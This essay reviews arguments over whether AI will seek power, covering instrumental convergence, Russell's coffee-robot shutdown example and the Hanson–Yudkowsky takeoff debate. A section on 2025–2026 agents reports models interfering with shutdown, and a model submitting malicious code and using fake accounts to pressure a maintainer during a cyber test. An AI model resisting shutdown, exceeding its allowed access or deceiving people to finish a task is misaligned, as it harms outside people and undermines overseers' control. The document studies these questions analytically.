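Engineers built capable AI without copying the brain, so they had no reason to expect it to share the brain's motives. Some psychologists and neuroscientists concluded that an AI would have no wish to rule anyone. The people who warned about AI mostly accepted that it need not share the brain's motives, but argued that a machine that didn't want power for its own sake might still seek it as a means to almost any goal. Recent AI agents have sometimes overstepped their limits to finish a task, much as that argument predicts, but the evidence that any of them seeks lasting power is far weaker.

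### Eagles, horns and elephants

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, set out the objection in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which Popular Science adapted as *We're told to fear robots*. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal and doesn't supply the goal. He compared the fear of an AI takeover to worrying that jet planes, since they can outfly eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. In people, intelligence comes with a desire to dominate rivals and amass resources because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. A designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat.

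Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and cooperate without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. Zador and LeCun took this as a sign that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They also argued that AI had no need to evolve a survival instinct because it never went through natural selection.

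Pinker also considered the danger that an AI might follow a badly worded goal too literally, with disastrous results. He thought this fear was self-refuting, because an AI clever enough to rewire brains would be clever enough to understand what people meant. But this conflicts with his first argument, that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If that argument is right, a machine can understand what people want without wanting it too.

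### A robot that plays chess

Yudkowsky had used the evolutionary argument himself in 2001. He argued that a young AI punched on the nose would feel no urge to hit back, because retaliation is a complicated instinct that evolution built into people, and such instincts don't appear in software by themselves. He thought the same of selfishness, and this gave him hope, since designers would not have to suppress a selfish nature that the AI never had. In 2008 he mocked old magazine covers that showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, because an insect-like alien would not share the artist's tastes.

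He thought the danger came from indifference. He wrote that an AI whose only goal was to reduce traffic congestion might run over pedestrians because it had never considered that this was bad.

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, turned this into a general argument in a March 2008 talk to AI researchers in Memphis, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He described a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so if it can foresee this, it has a reason to prevent it. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to break into other machines. If its goal changed, it might neglect chess, so it also has a reason to protect that goal. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected almost every sufficiently powerful AI to have them, whatever its design, unless its designers took great care.

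Omohundro supported this with a theorem from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in circles. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent can rule out all such losses only by acting as if it were maximising the expected value of a single score, called its utility function. Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would find and remove the flaws that expose it to these losses.

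*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) divides the argument into two parts. The *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This is Pinker's point about thinking and wanting, and it allows for shmoos as well as for an AI that cares only about making paperclips. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some means would help an agent across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He noted that few people feel a drive to file a tax return, but most file one because not filing would get in the way of their other plans.

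Each of these means comes with its own conditions, some of which Bostrom listed himself.

| Means | Why it helps with many goals | When the reason weakens or disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | An agent that has stopped can't work towards its goal | The goal is already complete, or a copy can carry on |
| Keeping its present goal | A future self with another goal will work for something else | Others will only cooperate with an agent that has visibly changed its goals |
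| Improving itself | A more capable agent succeeds more often | The agent can't be sure that its improved version will keep the same goal |
| Acquiring resources | Energy, money and computers are useful for most projects | The goal needs little, or taking more would provoke costly resistance |

Pinker, Zador and LeCun had therefore spent much of their effort rebutting a claim that these proponents did not make. Their articles are a fair answer to *The Terminator*, but Omohundro's robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off even without a survival instinct or testosterone. Omohundro wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew understood the idea easily, while members of his audiences had stood up red in the face to object.

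### Fetching the coffee

When LeCun posted the article on Facebook in September 2019, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied with a mathematical example. In it, a robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, but the robot can first press a button that disables the human.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance that the robot is switched off is *p*. The robot can expect a value of 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone, and it gets 1 if it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore the best plan however small *p* is, even though nobody has given the robot any hatred, ambition or fear of death.

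LeCun answered that he understood the argument but thought it applied only in a fantasy world, where people smart enough to build superintelligent machines were stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". In the example, a safeguard is a penalty *c* for pressing the button. The robot presses it only if *c* is less than *p*, so a large enough penalty solves the problem completely. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they retaliate, which also raises *c*.

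Both replies work for the button, but a capable robot has other options, such as locking the door or running a copy of itself elsewhere. The designers would have to penalize each one separately, and the robot would face no penalty for any they overlooked. Richard Mallah, another participant, wrote that there are too many caveats to add each one explicitly. The risk of retaliation also falls as the robot becomes more capable, so Zador's deterrent is weakest against the machines people worry about most.

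Russell cited Facebook as an example of a company that had given a powerful system the wrong objective, by choosing what to show people according to how often they clicked. LeCun replied that the company had stopped doing this years earlier, as people do when they notice bad side effects. The episode supports both of them, since skilled engineers did choose a bad objective, and they could correct it because their software had no way to resist. Russell wanted designers to stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead build systems that remain unsure what people want and so avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear.

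LeCun also argued that people could physically attack a dangerous machine, or build a second one designed only to neutralise it. He expected the second machine to win because he thought specialised machines beat general ones. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, but that Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity's survival. By then the participants were arguing about whether engineers could specify and correct a machine's goals, and evolution hardly came up. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who later proved theorems about when seeking power is optimal, wrote in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that he didn't think anyone had significantly changed their mind.

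### Goals that last

LeCun made two better points in passing. The first was that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay switched on. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes that the agent has a goal extending some way into the future, so a system that only does short tasks has little reason to protect itself between them. The second was that engineers used objectives to train the AI systems of 2019, but the finished programs carried out their tasks without pursuing any objective.

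The expected utility theorem doesn't show that an intelligent agent will seek power. It describes an agent whose choices are consistent, but almost any behaviour, including doing nothing, maximises some score. That score need not concern the distant future or reward gathering resources. A system also has little reason to remove an inconsistency that rarely harms it, just as people mostly manage despite having inconsistent preferences.

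*Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, identifies the same assumption. Drexler argued in 2019 that engineers can and should build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind. Carlsmith replied in effect that systems with goals are more useful for complicated work, so companies will build them deliberately or training will produce them by accident. Goertzel thought the whole range of possible goals mattered less than the goals real systems will have, which their makers and training will constrain. Bales and colleagues agree that more attention to those goals would improve arguments about power-seeking. Goertzel's objection is much harder to answer than the one about horns, because Bostrom's theses cover a wide range of possible goals without specifying which ones training will produce.

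Training can also produce something closer to an instinct. In one experiment that Bales and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI to collect apples and avoid monsters in a simple game. It learned to pick up shields, and it kept collecting them even where there were no monsters and the shields were useless. Collecting shields had become a habit, contrary to LeCun's assumption that a means disappears along with its purpose. Companies also train today's models on huge amounts of human writing, so a model may pick up some human motives without having evolved.

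Another recent objection concerns the second row of the table. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that drops a goal isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has the old one. That is true after the change, but beforehand the chess robot still has the goal of playing chess in the future and can foresee that it would play less if its goal changed. The objection therefore seems weakest for agents that plan ahead.

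### What agents did in 2025 and 2026

LeCun's 2019 description of AI is out of date. Companies now sell agents that work through long tasks with little supervision, and researchers can observe what these agents do when they meet an obstacle.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a test in 2025 that resembled Russell's example. It gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of simple maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it could finish. o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 when the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the interference stopped when the instructions clearly gave shutting down priority over the problems. Instrumental convergence predicts the first result, but another, simpler explanation is that training had rewarded o3 for getting past obstacles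 and the instructions left it unclear whether the shutdown was one. Palisade later reported that some newer models interfered even when explicitly told not to.

A more serious case happened by accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) left internet access on while testing whether models could break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted AISI's incident report, which listed 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported such actions in nine of 43 runs of the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5, which was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases. In the worst run, which AISI (2026) described in October, Mythos 5 submitted malicious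 code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed and did no known harm.

AISI's researchers then replayed the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. An honest mistake of this kind could explain the attacks without a drive for power. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

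These findings fit part of Omohundro's argument well. The model deceived a stranger and tried to gain unauthorized access because doing so would help with its assigned task, and nothing suggests a drive to dominate anyone. The findings also count against Pinker's second argument, since the model could state what was wrong with the attack and carried it out anyway. But the task was a test of hacking skill, and the model was not trying to preserve itself or collect resources for later. Newer Claude models attacked less often and more often stated that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement.

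Anthropic found four cases of Claude models breaking into real systems during tests whose designers had told the models they had no internet access. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), it then searched about 481 million transcripts from its own testing and training and found no other cases as severe. However, the first stage of the search flagged fewer than 2% of the transcripts for possible signs of internet access, so in most of them the model probably had no opportunity to break into a real system.

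## Could one AI project overtake the rest of the world?

A machine that seeks power is much less dangerous if others of similar strength can hold it in check. The early singularitarians expected no such rivals because they thought one project would improve its AI too quickly for anyone else to catch up. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has disputed this since 1998. Events have mostly supported Hanson on how AI would spread and how much hardware it would need, and Yudkowsky on what kind of AI would come first.

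Hanson is a borderline case of outside criticism. He had trained in physics and philosophy and worked for nine years as a computer researcher, and he took his arguments from economists who study growth. But he was also a long-standing Extropian. *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* lists a 1994 article on uploads for the magazine Extropy, and he later shared a blog with Yudkowsky. He agreed that machine intelligence would transform the world, and predicted that the world economy would then take between a month and a year to double, but he doubted that a single machine would capture the gains.

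### An engineer who gets 1% smarter

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, including Good, Drexler, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen commented, and Vinge replied to them.

In his own comment, Hanson criticised a picture that some readers had taken from Vinge, of an engineer that repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1% smarter. If the job stays equally hard, each round takes less time than the one before. If the first round takes a year, the next takes 1/1.01 of a year, and after 101 years the engineer has completed infinitely many rounds and is infinitely intelligent. But if each improvement is also 1% harder to find than the last, every round takes a year and there is no intelligence explosion.

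Hanson thought improvements usually get harder to find, because people make the easy ones first. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so further schooling eventually brings smaller gains. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the twentieth century, but at a steady pace. Computers had made engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the engineers' design tasks had become harder too. He also argued that faster thinking cuts some costs only once, so it gives the economy a single boost and needn't make it grow faster afterwards. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) estimated from long-run trends that the switch to explosive growth was roughly a century and a half away, unless some new technology greatly raised the return on investment.

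Vinge responded to Hanson's objection to calling the world after the Singularity unknowable, but not to his points about growth. Vinge still leaned towards thinking it unknowable, but admitted that a more level-headed view like Hanson's had come to seem more plausible. He continued to expect a very fast transition, mostly by analogy with past progress, but hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer.

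### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky gave Hanson a much fuller answer ten years later, in late 2008, when the two argued for weeks on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. MIRI reprinted the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for the scenario Yudkowsky expected, in which one AI would, within weeks or even hours, become far smarter than anything else and able to produce technology that would take people decades.

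Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this might work. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that a few brilliant ideas and a head start had not been enough because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

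He also listed conditions that affect how far a winner can pull ahead. The gap tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when each win makes the next one easier. It shrinks when competitors can copy one another, follow common standards or need one another's products. Hanson counted three surges in growth since our ancestors split from other apes: the arrival of humans, then farming, then industry. Humans completely outpaced the other apes. Farming and industry spread much more widely, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily between groups. He expected AI to spread in the same way.

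Yudkowsky thought Engelbart was the wrong comparison, because the mouse didn't change its users' brains. In his example, an AI is asked to find a better method for storing and retrieving memories. If its own memory uses the old method, it can install the new one in itself and start on the next problem with a better mind. Yudkowsky also described how an AI could speed up without any new idea, by taking over badly defended computers across the internet and getting ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if that made it only ten times as effective at first, every later improvement would run on all the extra hardware. He argued that other projects would gain little from its discoveries, because the AI projects of 2008 had such different designs that one could hardly use another's results.

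Hanson thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single hand-written program would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%. He accepted that if this could happen, and nobody could stop other people from trying, the only reasonable strategy was to build a friendly AI first. So they disagreed far more about how likely this was than about what to do if Yudkowsky was right.

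He found the speed hardest to believe, and the whole argument depends on it. If AI's capability doubles every year, a project three months ahead of its nearest rival is 19% more capable. If capability doubles every week, the same lead makes the project more than 8,000 times as capable, and the rival has no time to copy anything.

Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, argued that a project could gain a large lead without a single great insight. He imagined a firm that is the first to make emulated researchers more cheaply than it can hire human ones. It could set enormous numbers of them to work on better emulations, and it might earn more by waiting than by selling a product that would give its secret away. Hanson objected that the research wouldn't be free, because the firm could have rented out the computer time, and that other rich firms can pay for research too. James Miller,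 an economist who also took part, added that a rival with good prospects could raise the money from investors. Both points are sound, but they don't fully answer Shulman, because rivals can't buy research that cheaply while the firm keeps its emulations to itself, however much money they raise.

### The evidence from chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for a sudden jump was the human brain. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees only a few million years ago, and the two species still share most of their genes. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet only humans build cities and write programs. Natural selection worked blindly and at a roughly constant rate, and each new step towards the modern brain did not take ten times as long as the last. Yudkowsky concluded that better brain designs had not become harder to find, at least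 up to the human level.

Hanson replied that chimpanzees had fallen behind because useful genes hardly ever cross between species. Humans had copied one another's inventions, which limited the advantage of having them first. He asked what would stop rival AIs from copying one another too. Yudkowsky answered that a person can't install an improved brain algorithm. That explains why people might fall behind AIs, but his case that other AIs would fall behind too depended on their designs staying incompatible.

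Hanson also tried to test the theory. Yudkowsky thought that changes to the process of thinking matter most, so Hanson reasoned that the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did. As far as he could tell, all three had sped it up by similar amounts. Yudkowsky said it had not occurred to him to derive such a prediction. He was interested in how fast new designs appear, which is different from how many people or goods there are, since a better weapon can even reduce a population. The distinction is reasonable, but he offered no measurements of how fast designs appear, so Hanson could not test the theory that way.

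### A live debate and an open problem

According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011, in person, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post that compares their predictions with events, quotes several exchanges. Yudkowsky said that humans outcompete every other animal because of how their brains are built. Hanson asked the audience to imagine some humans with better-designed brains, alone in a forest. He thought everyone else would still outcompete them because of the knowledge societies have built up since people first had language.

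Yudkowsky guessed that AI at the time was about ten insights short of human level, and that perhaps only one or two of them were major. He expected a small group to find them. Hanson thought such powerful insights were rare. In his written follow-up, he predicted that the abilities of future superintelligences would come "mainly from vast mental content and computational resources".

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to state the disagreement in terms that economists could work with. He asked how much an AI gains when it uses its thinking to become a better thinker, by obtaining more or faster hardware or by improving its algorithms. He called this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment and described three possibilities, using the chain-reaction number *k* from his earlier essay.

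| Outcome | Value of *k* | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | Below 1 | Each gain costs much more than the last, so even millions of brilliant machines add little |
| Combustion | Slightly above 1 | AIs gradually take over more of the economy's thinking, and growth speeds up everywhere |
| Explosion | Well above 1, with quick returns | One AI improves its software or gets more hardware, and outruns everyone before it needs new chip factories |

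He attributed the middle position to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed this. Under that position, no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the world's progress in computer science.

The length of each round matters as well as *k*. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a few neutrons came out late. With the same *k* and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory would go through rounds slowly, like the reactor, while one that only has to edit its own code could go through many in a day.

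This improved on the 2008 debate by turning a clash of analogies into a question about a quantity, but Yudkowsky still had no model to estimate that quantity. He quoted the futurist Anders Sandberg, whose 2010 survey of models of technological speed-ups found a "notable lack" of any that showed how an intelligence explosion could occur. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down the curve it believed in and say which historical facts would contradict it, and he left that as an open problem. Economists have since estimated related returns for human research.

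### Would there be a warning?

Hanson had mainly objected to the idea that one AI would make the gains alone. In "Takeoff Speeds" (2018), alignment researcher Paul Christiano concentrated on how fast the gains would come. The questions are connected because a slower takeoff gives rivals time to copy the leader.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the argument that followed. Christiano reasoned that whenever someone can build an impressive machine, someone could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and that one would already have been useful. He concluded that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. He therefore predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.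 He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts, came to a similar conclusion in the same year. She reviewed the usual arguments for a sudden jump in AI and found none that made one likely, given how rarely other technologies have jumped. Her group did find some sudden jumps, including the increase in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons.

In his late 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky used the example of nuclear weapons, arguing that no slightly worse atomic bomb had given warning of the real one. He also thought that progress could be smooth on some measure and still take people by surprise. The post illustrates this with an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, and its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. The economy might not give a warning either, because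 governments can delay useful products such as self-driving cars, and a deceptive AI might hide what it can do.

Christiano had a better answer to the chimpanzee argument than Hanson did. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for millions of years. AI companies look for useful abilities all the time, and would make such a change as soon as they found it. Yudkowsky agreed that general ability should grow somewhat differently when people deliberately aim for it, but he didn't think this made a gradual path the most likely one.

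Even the chimpanzee timescale doesn't clearly favour either man. The seven million years between the common ancestor and modern humans are about 1.4% of the time since complex animals spread. The same share of the history of AI research up to 2021 is about a year. A takeoff lasting a year would be very quick by Christiano's standard, but far slower than a foom, which would take hours or weeks. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so Christiano's prediction remains untested.

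### The record to late 2026

Yudkowsky thinks he came out of the 2008 debate better than Hanson did. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives Hanson a slight advantage, though several commenters dispute individual verdicts. Events since the debate are still evidence against both men's positions.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Leading models learn from data and don't use Cyc |
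| Which comes first, emulated brains or AI? | Emulations, by a small margin | AI | AI |
| What will AI depend on most? | Hardware and accumulated knowledge | A few deep insights into algorithms | Vast computing and data, plus many improvements to algorithms |
| Will rival projects use similar designs? | Yes, as the field matures | Probably not | Most leading models are variants of one design, the transformer |
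| Who will build it? | A large industry | A small group | A few companies that spend billions |

Hanson's mistakes came partly from trusting experts. He accepted the view of most older AI researchers that success was many decades away, and combined it with projections that emulations would take two to six decades. He admired Cyc because its creator, Douglas Lenat, had concluded that AIs learn slowly when they know little. By 2011 he conceded that Cyc might hold too little information, or hold it in the wrong form. He also doubted that one measure of "smarts" could sum up what very different AIs can do. Today's leading models are more general than that doubt suggests, since the same model can write software, prove theorems and discuss history.

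That generality supports Yudkowsky's position, though less than he has claimed. He later recalled telling Hanson that even complex architectures should generalise across many kinds of task, and said that simple ones had since generalised even further. The post's author searched the book for the example Yudkowsky remembered giving and couldn't find it. Yudkowsky does argue in the book that an AI able to match people at biology research could also learn many other jobs.

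Yudkowsky's worst prediction was about hardware. In 2008 he estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the day, and maybe on one from 1996. The deep-learning boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose makers used graphics processors to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. From then until 2020, the computing power that developers used to train leading models doubled about every six months. One commenter partly defended him, arguing that newer models sometimes match older ones ten times their size. His estimate was also about running a finished mind, not training one. But researchers found the methods behind those smaller models in an industry with enormous computing budgets, and nobody has built anything like a human mind on a 1996 desktop.

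Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an AI would need to learn from people. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go without studying any human games and surpassed every human player, and Yudkowsky took this as support for his view. Hanson answered that he had always expected narrow tools to manage without human knowledge. The most general systems today are language models, which learn from a large share of everything people have written. This supports Hanson's view, although a future model might depend less on human writing.

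Hanson also predicted correctly that successful designs would spread. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and Google's competitors built their own models on it. Some commenters under the post still side with Yudkowsky here, because two language models can't simply exchange what they have learned and companies mostly train each new model afresh. They are right about the models' internal workings, but a company can train its model on the answers of a rival's model, which researchers call distillation. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that a US crackdown on distillation threatened the development of Chinese models.

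No company has pulled far ahead of the others so far. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and the best openly available models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the leaders. But rankings of public models don't measure how far ahead a company is in private. Axios reported the same month, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. This resembles Shulman's firm, which keeps its best researchers for itself. Unlike that firm, though, each company has at least one rival in the same position, and both still sell weaker models.

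In 2008 Yudkowsky listed some things that should not happen if he was right. One was that an AI that barely modified itself would keep improving smoothly as programmers pushed it to human level, then to the level of a very smart human and slightly beyond. The years since 2020 look much like that. Companies have trained a series of models, from ones that struggled with school arithmetic to ones that solve famous open problems, and that progress took years rather than weeks. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he expected an intelligence explosion only once an AI could do AI research as well as people can.

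AI is now getting close to that point. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model chose the experiments, drew the conclusions, and used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. The leading models' efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, a company three months behind would be half as efficient as the leader, a serious handicap but one it could recover from. One project could outrun all the others only if its lead were much longer or progress became much faster.

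## Do the returns to research allow runaway growth?

Nobody knows yet. Economists have reduced the question of an intelligence explosion to whether one measurable number is above or below 1, and the estimates for AI fall on both sides. They have shown that Good was wrong to say an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but they have not ruled one out.

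### The research equation

Yudkowsky had asked each side of his debate with Hanson to write down the growth curve it believed in. Economists already had a suitable equation, which Charles Jones, now at Stanford, introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = *c* R^λ A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, R is the amount of research effort, and *c* is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work side by side. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is lower, progress less than doubles because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers can keep improving technology by the same percentage every year. If it is lower, each further gain of the same percentage takes more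 work than the last.

In most industries R is a number of people, which grows slowly. But if A measures the efficiency of AI software and AIs can do all the research themselves, doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in step with A. Replacing R with A gives dA/dt = *c* A^(λ+φ), which means that each doubling of A takes 2^(1−λ−φ) times as long as the one before. Doublings get faster if λ + φ is more than 1 and slower if it is less. For Hanson's engineer, whose improvements got 1% harder to find each time it got 1% smarter, λ + φ is exactly 1.

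The table compares two cases in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year.

| | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| λ + φ | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.93 times | 1.07 times |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |
| Time for the next ten | 3.7 years | 27.9 years |
| Time for all later doublings together | About 3.7 years | No limit |

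In the first case, infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 years, while in the second, progress never stops but keeps getting slower. After three doublings the two cases are only about five months apart, so a few years of data may not be enough to tell which one is under way.

Economists can rarely measure λ and φ separately, but they can often measure the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which is the return to research. Technology's percentage growth rate is *c* R^λ A^(φ−1). When that rate holds steady, λ times the growth rate of research effort equals (1 − φ) times the growth rate of technology, so technology doubles λ/(1 − φ) times for each doubling of research effort. As long as φ is below 1, the return to research exceeds 1 exactly when λ + φ does. It is 1.2 in the first case and 0.86 in the second.

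### Ideas are getting harder to find

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with results across the American economy. They found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate. Keeping Moore's law going had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

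"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" confirmed Hanson's suspicion that improvements usually get harder to find, but it doesn't rule out runaway growth. Over the 43 years it covers, the density of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled about four times. Each doubling of research effort therefore brought about five doublings of density, far above the threshold of one for runaway growth. Chip progress didn't run away because denser chips did not produce more chip designers. For the whole economy, the return was only about a third of a doubling, so the answer depends heavily on which technology one measures.

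Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AIs take over the work behind Moore's law, and each doubling of computer speed lets them do that work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and the infinite series ends after four years. Solomonoff ignored the growing difficulty of the work, but if λ is 1, a return of 5 implies that φ is 0.8, which only stretches the total to about 4.7 years. The model's weak point is its assumption that factories could turn each new design into chips at an ever faster pace.

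The philosopher David Thorstad used the evidence on ideas in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", published in Philosophical Studies in 2024. He began this work at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had close ties to effective altruism, so he is a borderline case of an outside critic. Thorstad argued that rapid, sustained growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and that its best-known philosophical defenders, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, had not supplied it. He expected good ideas to become scarce, slow parts of the process to hold back the rest, and physical limits to constrain growth. He also pointed out that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess.

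Thorstad was right that the burden of proof falls on those who predict runaway growth, since Good and his successors had mostly assumed strong returns to research. But scarcer ideas slow growth only if the difficulty of finding them rises faster than the number of AI researchers, and Thorstad did not show that it would. The chess comparison is weaker still. Ord notes that chess ratings are logarithms. Gaining 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Neither scale is clearly the right measure of intelligence.

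### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel Prize the following year, asked how easily information can replace everything else that people make or use. Consumers may love their iPhones, he wrote, but they can't eat the phones' output. Growth could explode only if firms could keep replacing labour, energy and materials with ever cheaper computing.

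Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how far buyers shift from one input to another when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is above 1, the input that becomes cheaper takes a growing share of spending, while if it is below 1, that input's share shrinks and further improvements to it matter less and less. Hanson, in *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias, described one of Nordhaus's simulations in which growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. In that simulation, the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10% more productive every year and the elasticity is 1.25.

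Such an economy should show signs well before it takes off. For example, productivity growth should be rising, and the share of income going to owners of capital should be rising towards 100%. Nordhaus tested six such predictions. The data contradicted four of them, and productivity growth was slowing. He also looked at 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012 and found that people generally spend a smaller share of their money on goods that become relatively cheap. He concluded that the singularity was not near, which the Effective Altruism Forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* takes to mean not before 2100.

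His tests are good evidence against a takeoff that builds slowly across the whole economy, as Kurzweil's curves suggested. They are much weaker evidence against a feedback loop inside a few AI companies, which could accelerate while those companies were still too small to affect national statistics. His data also came from decades when computers could do only a narrow range of human work.

### The slowest task

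Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, asked what happens when AI does some research tasks but not others. They started from an observation the economist William Baumol made in the 1960s. Farming became enormously productive, but people can eat only so much, so farming shrank as a share of the economy and slow-changing services grew. The economy's growth then depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve. They showed that this effect can prevent explosive growth when AI takes over the production of ideas.

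Suppose research needs two inputs, thinking and equipment, with equal weights, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Research output is then

Y = 2 / (1/T + 1/E)

where T is the amount of thinking and E the amount of equipment. When both are 1, output is 1. Ten times as much thinking raises it to 1.8. As thinking grows without limit, 1/T disappears and output approaches 2. Unlimited intelligence with the same equipment would only double the pace of research.

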